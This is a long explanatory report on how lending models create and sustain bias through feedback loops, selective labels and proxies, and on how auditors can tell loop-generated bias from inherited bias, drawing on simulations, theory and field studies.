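Fagan's rule would help P. New loans all come from Q, so a model with the neighborhood variable and one without it would be equally accurate on them, and the lender would have to choose the one without. Many US lenders already do something similar. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said they look for fairer models mainly by removing one variable at a time and retraining. That helps when the error comes from a single variable, but it may achieve little if the model can identify P from several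 others.

### A recent test for proxies

Lenders usually look for proxies by asking whether a variable is intuitively connected to creditworthiness and by checking how strongly it correlates with a protected trait. Many then sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, but the people Black and colleagues interviewed said regulators had given them no standard measure.

A variable can be a proxy for a group even when its correlation with that group is weak, because the correlation averages over everyone. Weerts and colleagues illustrate a related problem with data on 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One variable is each person's relationship to the head of the household. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are men. Yet the association between this variable and sex is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of the other categories include many people of both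 sexes.

Sharma's test looks for the single most revealing value of a variable. We can follow its steps for neighborhood in our example:

1. Find the group's share of all applicants, written π. For G this is 540 of 2,200, or 24.5%.
2. Divide the variable into regions. For neighborhood these are P and Q, while a numerical variable such as income might have ten bands.
3. Find the group's share in each region and take the highest. G makes up 70% of applicants in P and 20% in Q, so the result is 70%.
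4. Choose how much evidence to require. The measure is the Bayes factor, B, which is how many times more common a region is among group members than among other people. The corresponding threshold for the group's share is Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ).
5. Flag the variable if the highest share reaches the threshold.

About 26% of G's applicants live in P, compared with 3.6% of other applicants, which gives a Bayes factor of 7.2. The lender flags neighborhood if it requires a factor of 3 (a threshold of 49%), but not if it requires a factor of 19 (a threshold of 86%).

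Sharma fixes the Bayes factor so that the test is equally demanding for groups of different sizes. A rule that flags any region where a group's share reaches 95% would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

The test also needs no repayment records, so a lender can run it on refused applicants as well as accepted ones, and selective labels do not distort it. Weerts and colleagues describe a simple check for proxy use that has the same advantages. The tester changes the suspected proxy and sees whether the decision changes. Switching an applicant's address from P to Q would turn a refusal into an approval. Together, the two checks would show that the lender is using a variable closely tied to G, but not that its estimate for P is wrong.

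In Sharma's simulations, the test detected a concentration of group members in a narrow band that ordinary correlation missed. When the band was 40 times as common among members as among others, the measured share was 86%, above the threshold of 83%, while the correlation was only 0.02. But the test can miss cases near the limit. When the band was truly 19 times as common, exactly the level required, the measured share averaged 78%, below the threshold.

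Sharma also proposes adjusting a flagged variable instead of deleting it. A second model uses the applicant's other variables to calculate a correction that makes the flagged variable less revealing. In California census data, the test flagged education because people who gave their race as "some other race" made up at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just over the 28% threshold. One version of the adjustment reduced that share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education had added to a model predicting income. However, Sharma required a Bayes factor of only 3 here, and the test would not have flagged education at the 19 used in the simulations.

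The test's main weakness is that it examines one variable at a time. The boys' school and the German car loans show why this matters. Sharma acknowledges that several variables can each pass and still reveal the group together. Weerts and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the protected trait from a whole set of variables, using the same type of model that makes the decisions. This can find combinations that reveal the group, but searching many of them also produces false alarms.

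The test also requires data on who belongs to each group. US lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, but Sharma warns that the method fails if the variable being tested is based on location, so a lender could not use such estimates to test neighborhood in P. Sharma works for Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The experiments used simulated and census data, so they do not show how the method performs on real loan applications.

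### Free text and agents

An agent that reads application letters or emails has access to writing style as well as facts, so it has more possible proxies than a model limited to a fixed list of variables. The available measurements mainly concern dialect. Sharma cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues, which found that in hypothetical situations, language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. A 2026 study by Kondapally and colleagues found that this kind of bias grew when models compared texts in different dialects side by side, which could matter for an agent that ranks applicants against one another.

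These results show that language models can react to a proxy in text. They do not show that agents learn such reactions from their own decisions, or how often they affect real loans. Researchers also do not seem to have measured how many more proxies an agent finds when it gathers its own information about applicants.

Proxies in text are also harder to test. Weerts and colleagues note that a tester can remove the word "women's" from a résumé and see whether its score changes, but cannot easily change a writing style that hints at gender while leaving everything else the same. Sharma suggests screening text for signs of group membership and rewriting it before it reaches the language model. Sharma does not test this idea, and notes that researchers have done little to check whether rewriting a text into standard American English preserves its meaning.

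## How do decisions change the people and outcomes the system learns from?

In the example of neighborhoods P and Q, the lender's records are misleading, but borrowers repay 85% of their loans whatever the lender believes about them. Real decisions also affect people. A refused applicant may give up on banks, miss the chance to expand a business, or borrow elsewhere at a higher price. The lender's later data may then accurately record a difference that its own decisions helped to create.

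### Five things a decision can change

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by the part of the process that the decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | After many refusals in P, people there stop applying |
| Individual | People's real circumstances | A shop owner uses a loan to buy equipment, earns more, and can afford her next loan more easily |
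| Feature | What the records show about people | A borrower repays and her credit score rises |
| Outcome | The result that the system predicts | The lender charges a higher interest rate to someone it considers risky, and the larger payments make default more likely |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan |

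The last of these loops kept P locked out in the earlier example. The other four can operate even if the lender sees every outcome.

Some evidence suggests that the first two matter in credit. Many people who want a loan never apply for one, and the economist Carlos Ladeira notes that research has largely overlooked them. In *Credit and Income*, Delis, Fringuellotti and Ongena compared small-business owners on either side of one bank's credit-score cut-off. Five years later, the owners who got loans had incomes more than 10% higher than the owners the bank refused.

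People can also change their records on purpose. Someone might open several credit lines to look better to a lender without becoming more able to repay. Generative AI can polish a job application without improving the applicant. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, use a theoretical model to show that the more applicants differ in how easily they can produce such material, the more the best hiring rule ignores it and relies on qualifications and work history. Employers who followed this rule would give more weight to records that earlier hiring decisions helped create.

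### What the loops do in simulation

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on the recommendation platform mentioned earlier. The platform has 1,000 users and recommends an item, such as a video, to users whose predicted chance of clicking on it is above 50%. In all but one simulation, average interest in the item, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

In the sampling simulation, users who do not get the recommendation leave, and new users replace them. The larger a group's current share of the platform, the more likely a new user is to come from it. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at about that level. The remaining users were unusually interested in the item. In a similar loop, a bank's approval rate for a group could rise while most of the group stopped applying.

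The shrinkage began with a real difference in interest between the groups, so the simulation does not show that a sampling loop would drive out an equally interested group. But a lender could start the same process by mistake if it refused good applicants from P and they stopped applying.

In another simulation, users were 20% more likely to click on an item if the platform recommended it and 20% less likely if it didn't. The platform's predictions were unbiased at first, but after about 10,000 steps they overstated group 1's interest by about 0.2 and understated group 2's by about the same amount, because the platform had learned from clicks it had influenced. When recommendations changed users' actual interests, the gap between the groups also widened.

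In this simulation, the feature loop reduced bias. The groups were equally interested, but the platform's records initially understated group 2's interest by 0.2. As users responded to recommendations, accurate new information replaced the old records, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. Similarly, a recent immigrant with a short credit history can repay a small loan and see her score rise to reflect her real ability to repay, but this correction cannot start if lenders refuse her.

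### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Suppose that after the unlucky trial in P, the lender keeps lending there but charges a higher interest rate, as it does wherever it estimates that fewer than 80% of borrowers will repay. At the standard rate, 85% of borrowers in P would repay, but the larger payments reduce this to 75%. The lender's estimate starts at 70%, rises to about 75% as results come in, and stays there. Because this is still below 80%, the lender keeps charging the higher rate.

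In this case, the lender sees the outcome of every loan, and its prediction is correct for borrowers who pay the higher rate. More loans on the same terms would only make the lender more confident in that prediction. It would have to offer some borrowers in P the standard rate to discover its mistake.

Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence the outcomes they forecast. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. The lender in P has two stable estimates. If it expects 85% of borrowers to repay, it charges the standard rate and 85% do. If it expects 75% to repay, it charges more and 75% do. The lender therefore cannot tell from stability which estimate is better for its borrowers, even though ten more in every hundred default under the second.

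In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) measured how a lower credit score affects later defaults. A lender's check of someone's credit report, called an inquiry, can lower that person's score. The scoring rule they studied counts several inquiries within 14 days as one, so two people with similar credit reports can have different scores because one person's second inquiry came just after the 14 days ended. An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. It raised the share of people who defaulted over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among those with earlier derogatory marks, such as missed payments, but did not affect defaults among people with clean records.

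For this second group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. This is strong evidence that a score can cause some of the defaults it predicts, because the study's design separates the effect of the score from that of the borrower's history. The study does not compare protected groups, but if one group has more people with derogatory marks, the same drop in scores would cause more defaults in that group.

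Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring company would want to limit these defaults if it aimed for accurate forecasts, but not if it aimed to separate defaulters from non-defaulters. The example of P suggests why. A forecast that everyone in P will repay is wrong 15% of the time at the standard rate and 25% of the time at the higher rate, so the higher rate makes outcomes harder to forecast. But it also creates a gap in defaults between P and Q, which makes neighborhood look useful for telling defaulters from non-defaulters.

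### How equal approval rates can lower a group's credit scores

Early research on fairness in machine learning mostly compared groups at the moment of decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to the groups afterwards. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises if she repays and falls if she defaults. If someone with score x repays with probability ρ(x), the expected change in her score after getting a loan is

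Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for default. The model assumes that a refusal leaves the score unchanged. To find the change in a group's average score, multiply Δ(x) by the share of the group that has score x and gets a loan, then add up the results for all scores.

In an invented example, repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 100, so a loan raises her expected score if her chance of repaying is more than two-thirds. The bank earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it wants to lend only to people with a chance above 80%. In group B, 80 of every 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 20 have a 50% chance. In group A, 20 of every 100 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 70% chance, 32 have a 50% chance and 28 have a 30% chance. The bank approves the safest applicants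 in each group first.

| Share of group A approved | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7.0 |
| 40% | +8.0 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% (the bank's own choice for group B) | −4.4 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. Lending somewhat more than the bank would choose helps group A, because some people the bank considers too risky would still gain on average. Once more than 40% of the group has borrowed, each further loan lowers the average, and beyond 72% the group is worse off than if nobody in it had borrowed.

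Now suppose the bank has to approve the same share of each group, a rule called demographic parity. The effect on group A depends on its size. If A makes up less than a sixth of all applicants, the bank makes most of its money from B, so it profits most by approving 80% of each group, and A's average score falls. If A makes up between a sixth and a quarter, the most profitable common rate is 72%, and A's average score does not change. If A makes up between a quarter and a half, that rate is 40%, which is the best result for A. Liu and colleagues prove that "over-eager" lending can lower the disadvantaged group's average score in this way when the group is small enough.

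Equality of opportunity, which compares only people who would repay, can have the same effect. If the bank kept lending to 80% of group B, it would have to approve about 77% of group A, whose average score would fall by 2.8 points. Liu and colleagues found settings where equality of opportunity helps a group that demographic parity harms, and others where the reverse happens. Equality of opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

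These results assume that the bank judges repayment correctly. If it underestimates how likely a group is to repay, as the lender did in P, requiring it to approve more people is more likely to help. Suppose the 32 people in group A whom the bank gives a 50% chance of repaying actually have an 85% chance. Approving 80% of the group would then raise its average score by 12.4 points. To predict the effect of an equal-approval rule, a regulator would therefore need to know whether low scores reflect a real difference in repayment or an error by the lender.

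Liu and colleagues propose that the bank instead choose the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. In the example, this rate would be 40% if the limit allowed it, but the bank would give up all its profit on group A. The method also requires an accurate forecast of how loans affect people's scores. When they tested their theory on credit-score data from 2003, the results agreed with it, but they had to assume how much scores would change after a loan.

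### What later work changed

The 2018 model covers a single round of lending. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) follows a similar simulated lender over many rounds. A group's average score changes a little after each repayment or default, and a monitor continually estimates the gap between the groups' averages. The paper applies the monitor to one lender that only maximizes its own reward and another that also tries to equalize opportunity in each decision. A real lender could use such a monitor to notice a gap that grows even though its decisions pass a fairness test each time.

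The assumption that refusals do no harm has also become harder to defend. Liu and colleagues rely on it to prove that a profit-maximizing bank never lowers a group's average score if it lends more cautiously than is needed for borrowers' scores to improve. In the example, if each refusal lowered an applicant's score by 10 points, the bank's own choice for group A would lower the average by 1 point instead of raising it by 7. Liu and colleagues note that a denied application may lower a real score, though by much less than a default, and they show how to add this effect to the model. Duarte and Fonseca's result suggests that even small reductions can matter for people who already have derogatory marks.

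A falling credit score does not always mean that a loan harmed the borrower. Azevedo, Lafortune and colleagues (2019) studied a bank in Paraguay that used an algorithm to offer loans to people it could not assess by traditional methods. Applicants who qualified ended up with lower credit scores, but some reported significant economic benefits. A lender that measured the effect of its loans only by credit scores would have missed those benefits, and its next model might have rated the borrowers as worse risks.

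### One lender's refusals and its rivals' applicants

A refused applicant may go to another lender, so the first lender's decisions affect who applies to the second. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a low-rate bank and 850 of them would repay. The bank approves 90% of these good borrowers and, by mistake, 20% of the bad ones. It turns away 85 good borrowers and 120 bad ones. A rival that receives only these rejected applicants faces a pool in which 41% would repay, compared with 85% at the first bank. Unless the rival can tell good borrowers from bad, it has to charge all of them a high rate. Hachem (2020) argues in a theoretical paper, *Inefficiently Low Screening with Walrasian Markets*, that lenders choose too selectively because they ignore this cost to others.

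The harm also depends on whether lenders misjudge the same people. If the rival is as accurate as the first bank but makes unrelated mistakes, only about 9 of the 850 good borrowers will be refused by both banks. If it makes identical mistakes, both will refuse the same 85. Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2026) study such overlapping errors in a theoretical model in *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies*. Nordqvist (2026), in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, says this risk can arise when lenders rely on overlapping data or similar systems.

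The model's borrowers differ in whether they will repay and in how hard this is for a lender to recognize, which Farboodi and colleagues call opacity. Borrowers try the cheapest lenders first and move on to more expensive ones if refused. When lenders' errors overlap, the market splits into three segments. Lenders in the first do basic screening and offer low rates. Those in the second invest in better screening, recognize good borrowers whom the first missed, and charge more. Those in the third lend to anyone at very high rates. The good borrowers who are hardest to assess therefore pay the highest rates.

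Nordqvist reports that everyone eventually gets credit in the basic version of the model, so misjudged borrowers pay more for credit rather than going without it. The average borrower may pay more than in a market where lenders make independent mistakes, even though each lender is equally accurate in both.

*Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also finds that refusals by a less skilled lender can improve the pool for a more skilled one. In this version, any borrower who fools the skilled lender also fools the less skilled one. The less skilled lender therefore lends to some bad borrowers whom the skilled lender would have approved by mistake, and refuses good borrowers whom only the skilled lender can recognize.

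New technology can help or harm the borrowers who pay the most. If AI makes the most opaque borrowers cheaper to assess, specialized lenders can offer some of them better rates, and competition lowers rates for those who remain with the most expensive lenders. In the 2025 version, data sharing that mainly helps lenders assess more transparent borrowers benefits the most opaque borrowers if it covers only the most transparent applicants, but harms them if it covers a wider range.

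The 2025 model does not include protected groups or lenders that retrain on their own results. If people in one group more often have short or irregular financial records, more of that group's good borrowers would end up in the expensive segments. The model also assumes the interest rate does not affect whether someone repays. If high rates caused some defaults, as in the example of P, the expensive lenders' own records would appear to justify their prices.

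## How does this differ from bias in skewed training data, and how can the two be told apart?

Suppose two lenders refuse everyone who applies from neighborhood P. One is an established bank that trained its model to imitate its loan officers, who had avoided the area for 20 years. The other is the lender from the earlier examples, which made ten trial loans in P and stopped after three borrowers defaulted. Nobody could tell from this year's decisions which model learned from prejudice and which learned from bad luck.

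The established bank's model has inherited bias, which was in the data before the model made any decisions. The other lender's model has loop-generated bias, which arises or grows because a system learns from the results of its own decisions. The two need different repairs, and the bank could start by no longer treating its officers' decisions as the right answers. The other lender needs to make more loans in P. It has no false records to remove, since three of its ten borrowers did default.

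| | Inherited bias | Loop-generated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | In records that are older than the system | In the results of the system's own decisions |
| Does it need past prejudice? | Often, though poor measurement can also cause it | No, chance is enough |
| Does more data of the same kind cure it? | No, if the new records contain the same error | No, if the new records still leave out refused people |
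| Does it grow? | Not by itself | It can grow, persist or shrink |
| Whom does it harm? | Usually the group that earlier decisions harmed | Whichever group has bad luck, most often one with few records |

More data of the same kind does not fix either problem, but for different reasons. Another 10,000 decisions by the same loan officers would only help the bank's model imitate them more closely. The other lender could make another 10,000 loans in neighborhood Q without correcting its error about P, but a few hundred loans in P would probably be enough to correct it.

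People who know a bank's history can often guess which groups its old records disadvantage, but they are less likely to guess whom a loop will harm (last row of the table), because it could be a group that has never faced prejudice from lenders and that no auditor thought to check.

### When skewed data and a loop combine

Automated systems usually start with records shaped by people's earlier decisions, so the two kinds of bias are often mixed. Suppose the lender had only 10 loans in P instead of 100 because its loan officers were prejudiced. The records are accurate, but there are too few of them. With 10 loans, the chance that the lender stops lending in P right after the trial is 18%, compared with 7% with 100, so the inherited shortage accounts for about 11 of the 18 percentage points. If an unlucky result does stop the lending, the loop makes the refusal last, because the lender gets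 no new repayment records from P.

The loop also changes which inherited errors remain, because further lending corrects only those that make a group look too good. Suppose a lender inherits errors about 20 neighborhoods, half of them too favorable and half too harsh. After several rounds of retraining, mostly the harsh errors would remain, and the model could look as if consistent prejudice had produced it.

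An inherited imbalance can also get worse if badly treated users leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds in a theoretical model that, under fairly mild conditions, gaps in group representation widen over time, and the disadvantaged group may eventually disappear from the system.

Pagan and colleagues connect the kinds of loop to three standard types of bias in data:

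- Representation bias means that the data do not reflect the people on whom the system is used. Loops that change who applies, or whose outcomes the lender sees, can affect it.
- Historical bias means that the data describe the world accurately, but the world reflects earlier unfair treatment. Loops that change people's real circumstances can affect it.
- Measurement bias means that a recorded fact is a worse stand-in for what it is supposed to measure in some groups than in others. An example is the use of arrests to measure crime when police arrest some groups more readily. Loops that change people's records or outcomes can affect it.

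These terms describe what is wrong with the data, not what caused it. Both lenders in the opening example have too few records from P, so finding representation bias would not show which of them has a loop. The finding would still help them choose a remedy, because new loans in P would supply the missing outcomes. New loans would do less to correct historical bias. If years of refusals have left people in P poorer and less able to repay, the new repayment records will accurately reflect that.

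### Start from balanced data

One way to tell the two kinds of bias apart is to test the system without skewed training data. A tester creates groups that are truly equal, gives the system the same number of fair records on each, and lets it make decisions and learn from them. If a gap between the groups then appears, skewed training data cannot be the cause.

A tester needs to run the simulation repeatedly, because a loop creates bias only some of the time. If P and Q each had 100 trial loans, the lender would refuse exactly one of the two groups right after the trial in about 12% of runs. A single run would probably show nothing wrong, while 30 runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one such case.

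Equal numbers of training records do not guarantee equal treatment. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommendation platform began with 500 records from each of two groups. These records were so noisy that the first model predicted a 50% chance of clicking for everyone. The platform then learned only from users to whom it recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group more interested in the item, but this took much longer for the other group, whose members seldom got the recommendation.

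The test is harder to run on a language model, which may have absorbed associations from its training text. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their hiring game by inventing four groups and giving every candidate the same 90% chance of success in every job. To check for existing preferences, they also asked each model to fill each of 20 jobs 20 separate times, with no earlier hires to learn from. They then calculated an index of how unevenly the model spread each group across four types of job, ranging from 0 for an even spread to 2 if every group gets only one type.

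The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Because these are below 0.25, the random baseline for a 40-round game, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had no initial associations. But this comparison is too lenient, because random choices score higher in small samples, and 400 random choices would score only about 0.02. When the models answered without reasoning first, four of the five scored between 0.10 and 0.23, so they probably had some initial preference, perhaps only for a certain name or position in the list. This preference was small compared with the leading models' average score of 1.39 in the full game, so most of the sorting still seems to have developed during play.

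A positive result in this kind of test proves that a system can create bias without skewed data, but not that this happened at a particular bank, because the bank's real records were never balanced.

### Repeat the run and see who is harmed

A computer simulation generates its random events from a starting number called a seed, so a tester can change the seed to rerun the same system with different random events. If a different group loses each time, the bias must arise during the run. If the same group always loses, the cause was probably there from the start.

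Wu and colleagues ran the hiring game 30 times with each model and measured how much each group's mix of jobs changed between runs. A score of 0 means the mix never changed. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for human players, which suggests most of the bias was new in each run. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score, 0.30, when it answered without reasoning first. It also had the highest score in the check for initial preferences, so some of its bias probably existed before the game began.

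A high score is evidence of loop-generated bias only if the model also sorts the groups strongly within each run. A model that hired at random would score high too, because its results would differ from run to run.

The same neighborhood can also lose in most runs without any prejudice in the data. Suppose the lender has 10 trial loans in P and 100 in Q. In the runs where it refuses only one neighborhood right after the trial, it refuses P about three-quarters of the time, because P has fewer records. A tester can check this by rerunning the simulation with 100 trial loans in each neighborhood. The two should then lose about equally often.

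A working lender cannot replay its own history, so it has to run this test on a simulated market. *FairSense* (2025) describes a framework for such simulations at the design stage. The designer has to model how decisions change the applicants as well as how the model scores them, because a loop involves the whole system and its surroundings. In the paper's lending example, each decision changes a person's credit score by a random amount. The results can only be as reliable as the designer's assumptions about those changes.

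### Approve a random sample

A lender can test its real decisions by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If they repay more often than the model predicted, and retraining the model on their repayment records closes the gap between groups, the gap persisted because the lender lacked those records for people it refused.

Suppose the lender approves 100 randomly chosen applicants from P and 85 of them repay. This result would be very unlikely if the true repayment rate were 70%, as the lender's model predicts. But the lender would need a larger sample to be confident that the rate is above its 80% cut-off. If the true rate is 85%, about 370 loans would give the lender an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. P has only 200 applicants a year, so the test would take almost two years even if the lender approved them all.

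This test can show that the lender's refusals are now preserving the error, but not how the error began. The established bank would get the same result, since its officers were also wrong about P.

If the gap does not close, several explanations remain. The groups may really differ in how often they repay, perhaps because of earlier refusals. The outcome may be a biased measure, in which case a random sample will repeat the bias. The lender may have charged the sampled borrowers a higher interest rate, which can cause defaults. To rule this out, the lender has to offer them the same terms as other borrowers.

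### Compare the system with its first data

A lender that has kept its original records can also estimate how much the bias has grown since. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models that retrain on a growing mix of examples labeled by people and examples labeled with the help of earlier versions of the model. It measures amplification as the bias in a later model's predictions minus the bias in the original human-labeled data. If loan officers approved one group 5 percentage points less often than another, and the gap in the model's approvals is 12 points after five years, the amplification is 7 points.

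The loop may not account for all 7 of those points. A model can exaggerate a gap the first time it learns from the data, before it has made any decisions. If the first version already had a gap of 8 points, only 4 points appeared later. Some of those 4 could reflect changes in who applied that had nothing to do with the model, such as those caused by the closure of a local factory. The lender could check this by running the first and latest versions of the model on the same set of applicants.

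### Why ordinary audits miss the loop

All these tests take extra work. An ordinary audit uses the records a lender already has, which contain outcomes only for the people it approved. In the P and Q example, 85% of this year's borrowers repay, both in protected group G and outside it, so the lender's approvals are right equally often for both groups and its records appear fair.

The auditor can still see that the lender approved 74% of applicants from G and 96% of everyone else. But the lender can defend this gap by pointing to P's poor repayment record, and the auditor can check that defense only against the ten trial loans.

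The proof of Proposition 3.1 by Valdrighi and colleagues shows how equal results among accepted people can hide a gap among all applicants. Take the standard that compares how many people in each group would repay. The repayment rate among approved borrowers is

μ × g/a,

where μ is the share of all the group's applicants who would repay, g is the share of those good borrowers whom the lender approves, and a is the group's overall approval rate. The ratio g/a measures how successfully the lender picks good borrowers. If it differs between groups, it can hide a difference in μ.

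Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan. The lender approves 60 of the 100, and 54 of those repay. In another group, 60 of 100 applicants would repay. The lender approves 40 of the 100, and 36 of those repay. The repayment rate among approved borrowers is 90% in both groups, although the share of all applicants who would repay differs by 20 percentage points.

Valdrighi and colleagues used a simulated lending market to show what happens when a system checks equality of opportunity only among accepted people, where the measured disparity is always zero. Three methods designed to limit unfairness ended with true gaps of 30, 37 and 41 points, while a method designed only to maximize profit had a gap of 38. The researchers then gave the method with the 37-point gap the outcomes that refused applicants would have had. Its gap fell to 5 points, which shows that it had failed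 because it lacked this information.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

An auditor can instead use a model to predict how refused applicants would have repaid, and combine those predictions with the real outcomes of accepted ones. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how prediction errors then distort the measured disparity. For the difference in the share of each group who would repay, their Theorem 3.2 gives

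measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the rejection rates in groups 1 and 0, and ε₁ and ε₀ are the average prediction errors (predicted minus true repayment rate) among the people refused in each group.

G is group 1 and everyone else is group 0. The lender refused 140 of 540 applicants from G, so r₁ is 0.259, and 60 of 1,660 others, so r₀ is 0.036. It predicts that 70% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, but 85% would have, so both errors are −0.15. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap is 0.259 × (−0.15) − 0.036 × (−0.15), or about −0.033. G appears to repay 3.3 percentage points less often than everyone else.

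The lender's predictions are equally wrong about the refused applicants in both groups. A gap appears only because the lender refuses a larger share of G and so uses more of these wrong predictions for that group. An auditor who confirmed that the predictions were equally accurate for both groups would miss the gap.

If the audit instead compares how often decisions are correct, the error term has the opposite sign, because underestimating how many refused applicants would repay makes refusals look more justified. For equality of opportunity, each group's measured rate is its true rate multiplied by 1 − rε/φ, where φ is the share of the group that appears able to repay after the predictions are filled in. The table applies all three formulas to the example.

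| How far G falls below everyone else, in percentage points | Truth | Accepted people only | With predictions filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Share of decisions that are correct | 15.6 | 0 | 12.3 |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 22.3 | 0 | 19.4 |

Here, filling in refused applicants' outcomes with even poor predictions reveals most of the two real gaps, which is much better than leaving those applicants out. But it also creates a false gap in repayment, which the lender might use to justify its refusals. If the model predicted that no refused applicant would have repaid, the measured gap in approvals of good borrowers would return to zero.

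For the first two standards, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the true gap stays within a chosen limit if the measured gap and the error term are each at most half that limit. For example, if both are at most 2.5 points, the true gap is at most 5 points. An auditor cannot observe the error term, so they estimate it from people the lender accepted at some stage, giving more weight to those who resemble the people it now refuses. The auditor then adds a safety margin, which is wider when there are few records or when accepted and refused people are very different.

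In P, the only such people are the ten trial borrowers. Seven of them repaid, exactly as the lender's model predicts, so the estimated error would be zero. The auditor could tell that the estimate might be wrong only from the wide safety margin.

### An audit of Australian consumer loans

In *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova tested how much an audit changes if it covers only funded loans. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, made between July 2017 and July 2019 by people new to the bank. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of Australian regions with those from other regions. The disadvantaged regions accounted for 21.7% of all applications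 and 19.7% of the funded ones.

Nobody knows whether the other applicants would have repaid, so the researchers used the bank's data to build one model of its funding decisions and another of defaults. They used these models to generate an artificial decision and outcome for every applicant. They then trained several credit models under selective labels and tested each one, first on all the applicants set aside for testing, then on only the funded ones.

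For every model, testing on funded applicants understated the gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions. It also made some models look more accurate than they were, including those trained only on funded applicants. A lender that trained and audited its model on funded loans alone would therefore have overestimated both its fairness and its accuracy.

These errors might differ in size at a real bank. The researchers based the artificial outcomes on funded loans, so they in effect assumed that refused applicants would repay like funded applicants with the same recorded features. Their experiment therefore could not include a mistake like the lender's underestimate of P. A lender can also easily avoid the error in the risk gap, because it can calculate predicted risk for all its applicants without knowing who would repay.

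### What an auditor can know without the missing outcomes

An auditor who does not trust any predictions about refused applicants can still calculate a range for the share of good borrowers who were approved. In the P and Q example, 340 of the 400 approved applicants from G repay. If none of the 140 refused applicants would have repaid, the lender approved all of G's good borrowers. If all 140 would have repaid, it approved 340 of 480, or 71%. For everyone else, the same calculation gives a range of 96% to 100%. The true gap could therefore be anything from 29 points against G to 4 points in its favor, so the auditor cannot tell from the records alone which group is worse off.

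Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study audits that measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates. Their method checks whether the current algorithm would be one of the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If not, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in legal disputes about whether a lender or employer had a less discriminatory option. The work is theoretical so far, and the researchers are still developing the software and applications to real data.

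They also show that an auditor can get exact answers by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same recorded features. This requires the lender to accept some applicants of every kind. The lender in the example accepts nobody from P, so it would have to start lending there again before an auditor could use this method.

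## What has been found in lending?

Most of the public evidence on credit concerns single steps of the feedback loop. To observe the whole loop, researchers would have to follow one lender through several rounds in which its model refuses some applicants, retrains on the loans it granted, and decides on the next applicants. They would also need some way of knowing how the refused applicants would have repaid. None of the lending studies below does all of this, though such a study may exist elsewhere, and lenders may have done the work privately.

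Simulations run the whole feedback loop. In the lending market that Valdrighi and colleagues simulated, systems that learned only from accepted applicants ended with gaps of 30 points or more between groups. But the researchers chose how the borrowers behaved, so the results show that a loop can produce such gaps, not whether any real lender has one.

Field data exist for some links in the feedback loop. They show how refused applicants differ from approved ones, how badly a model misjudges applicants after learning only from approved loans, and how a thin credit record makes a person harder to assess. There is almost no public evidence on whether a lender's errors persist after its model is retrained.

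### Three weeks without refusals

From December 2 to 22, 2017, a Chinese online lender made small loans to applicants without screening them. Lu, Zhang and Li (2019), in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction*, followed the resulting 5,214 loans for 13 months. The paper is inconsistent about whether the company approved every applicant or a random 40% of them, but either would give a fair sample of applicants.

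The company normally approved 40–45% of applicants. Its staff decided by hand, using information such as age, education, income and home city. Of 5,450 loans they had approved in September 2017, 36% defaulted, meaning the borrower had not paid off the loan three months after it was due. In the experiment, 59% defaulted.

Lu and colleagues' figures suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of the people the company usually turned away would have repaid, provided that applicants in December resembled those in September. The study does not report on this group separately, so this is an estimate from its other figures. Suppose 100 people apply. The staff would normally approve about 40, of whom 14 would default. When the company lent to everyone, 59 in 100 defaulted, so about 45 of the 60 people usually refused must have defaulted and 15 repaid. If the staff would have approved 45 people instead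 of 40, about 12 of the other 55 repaid.

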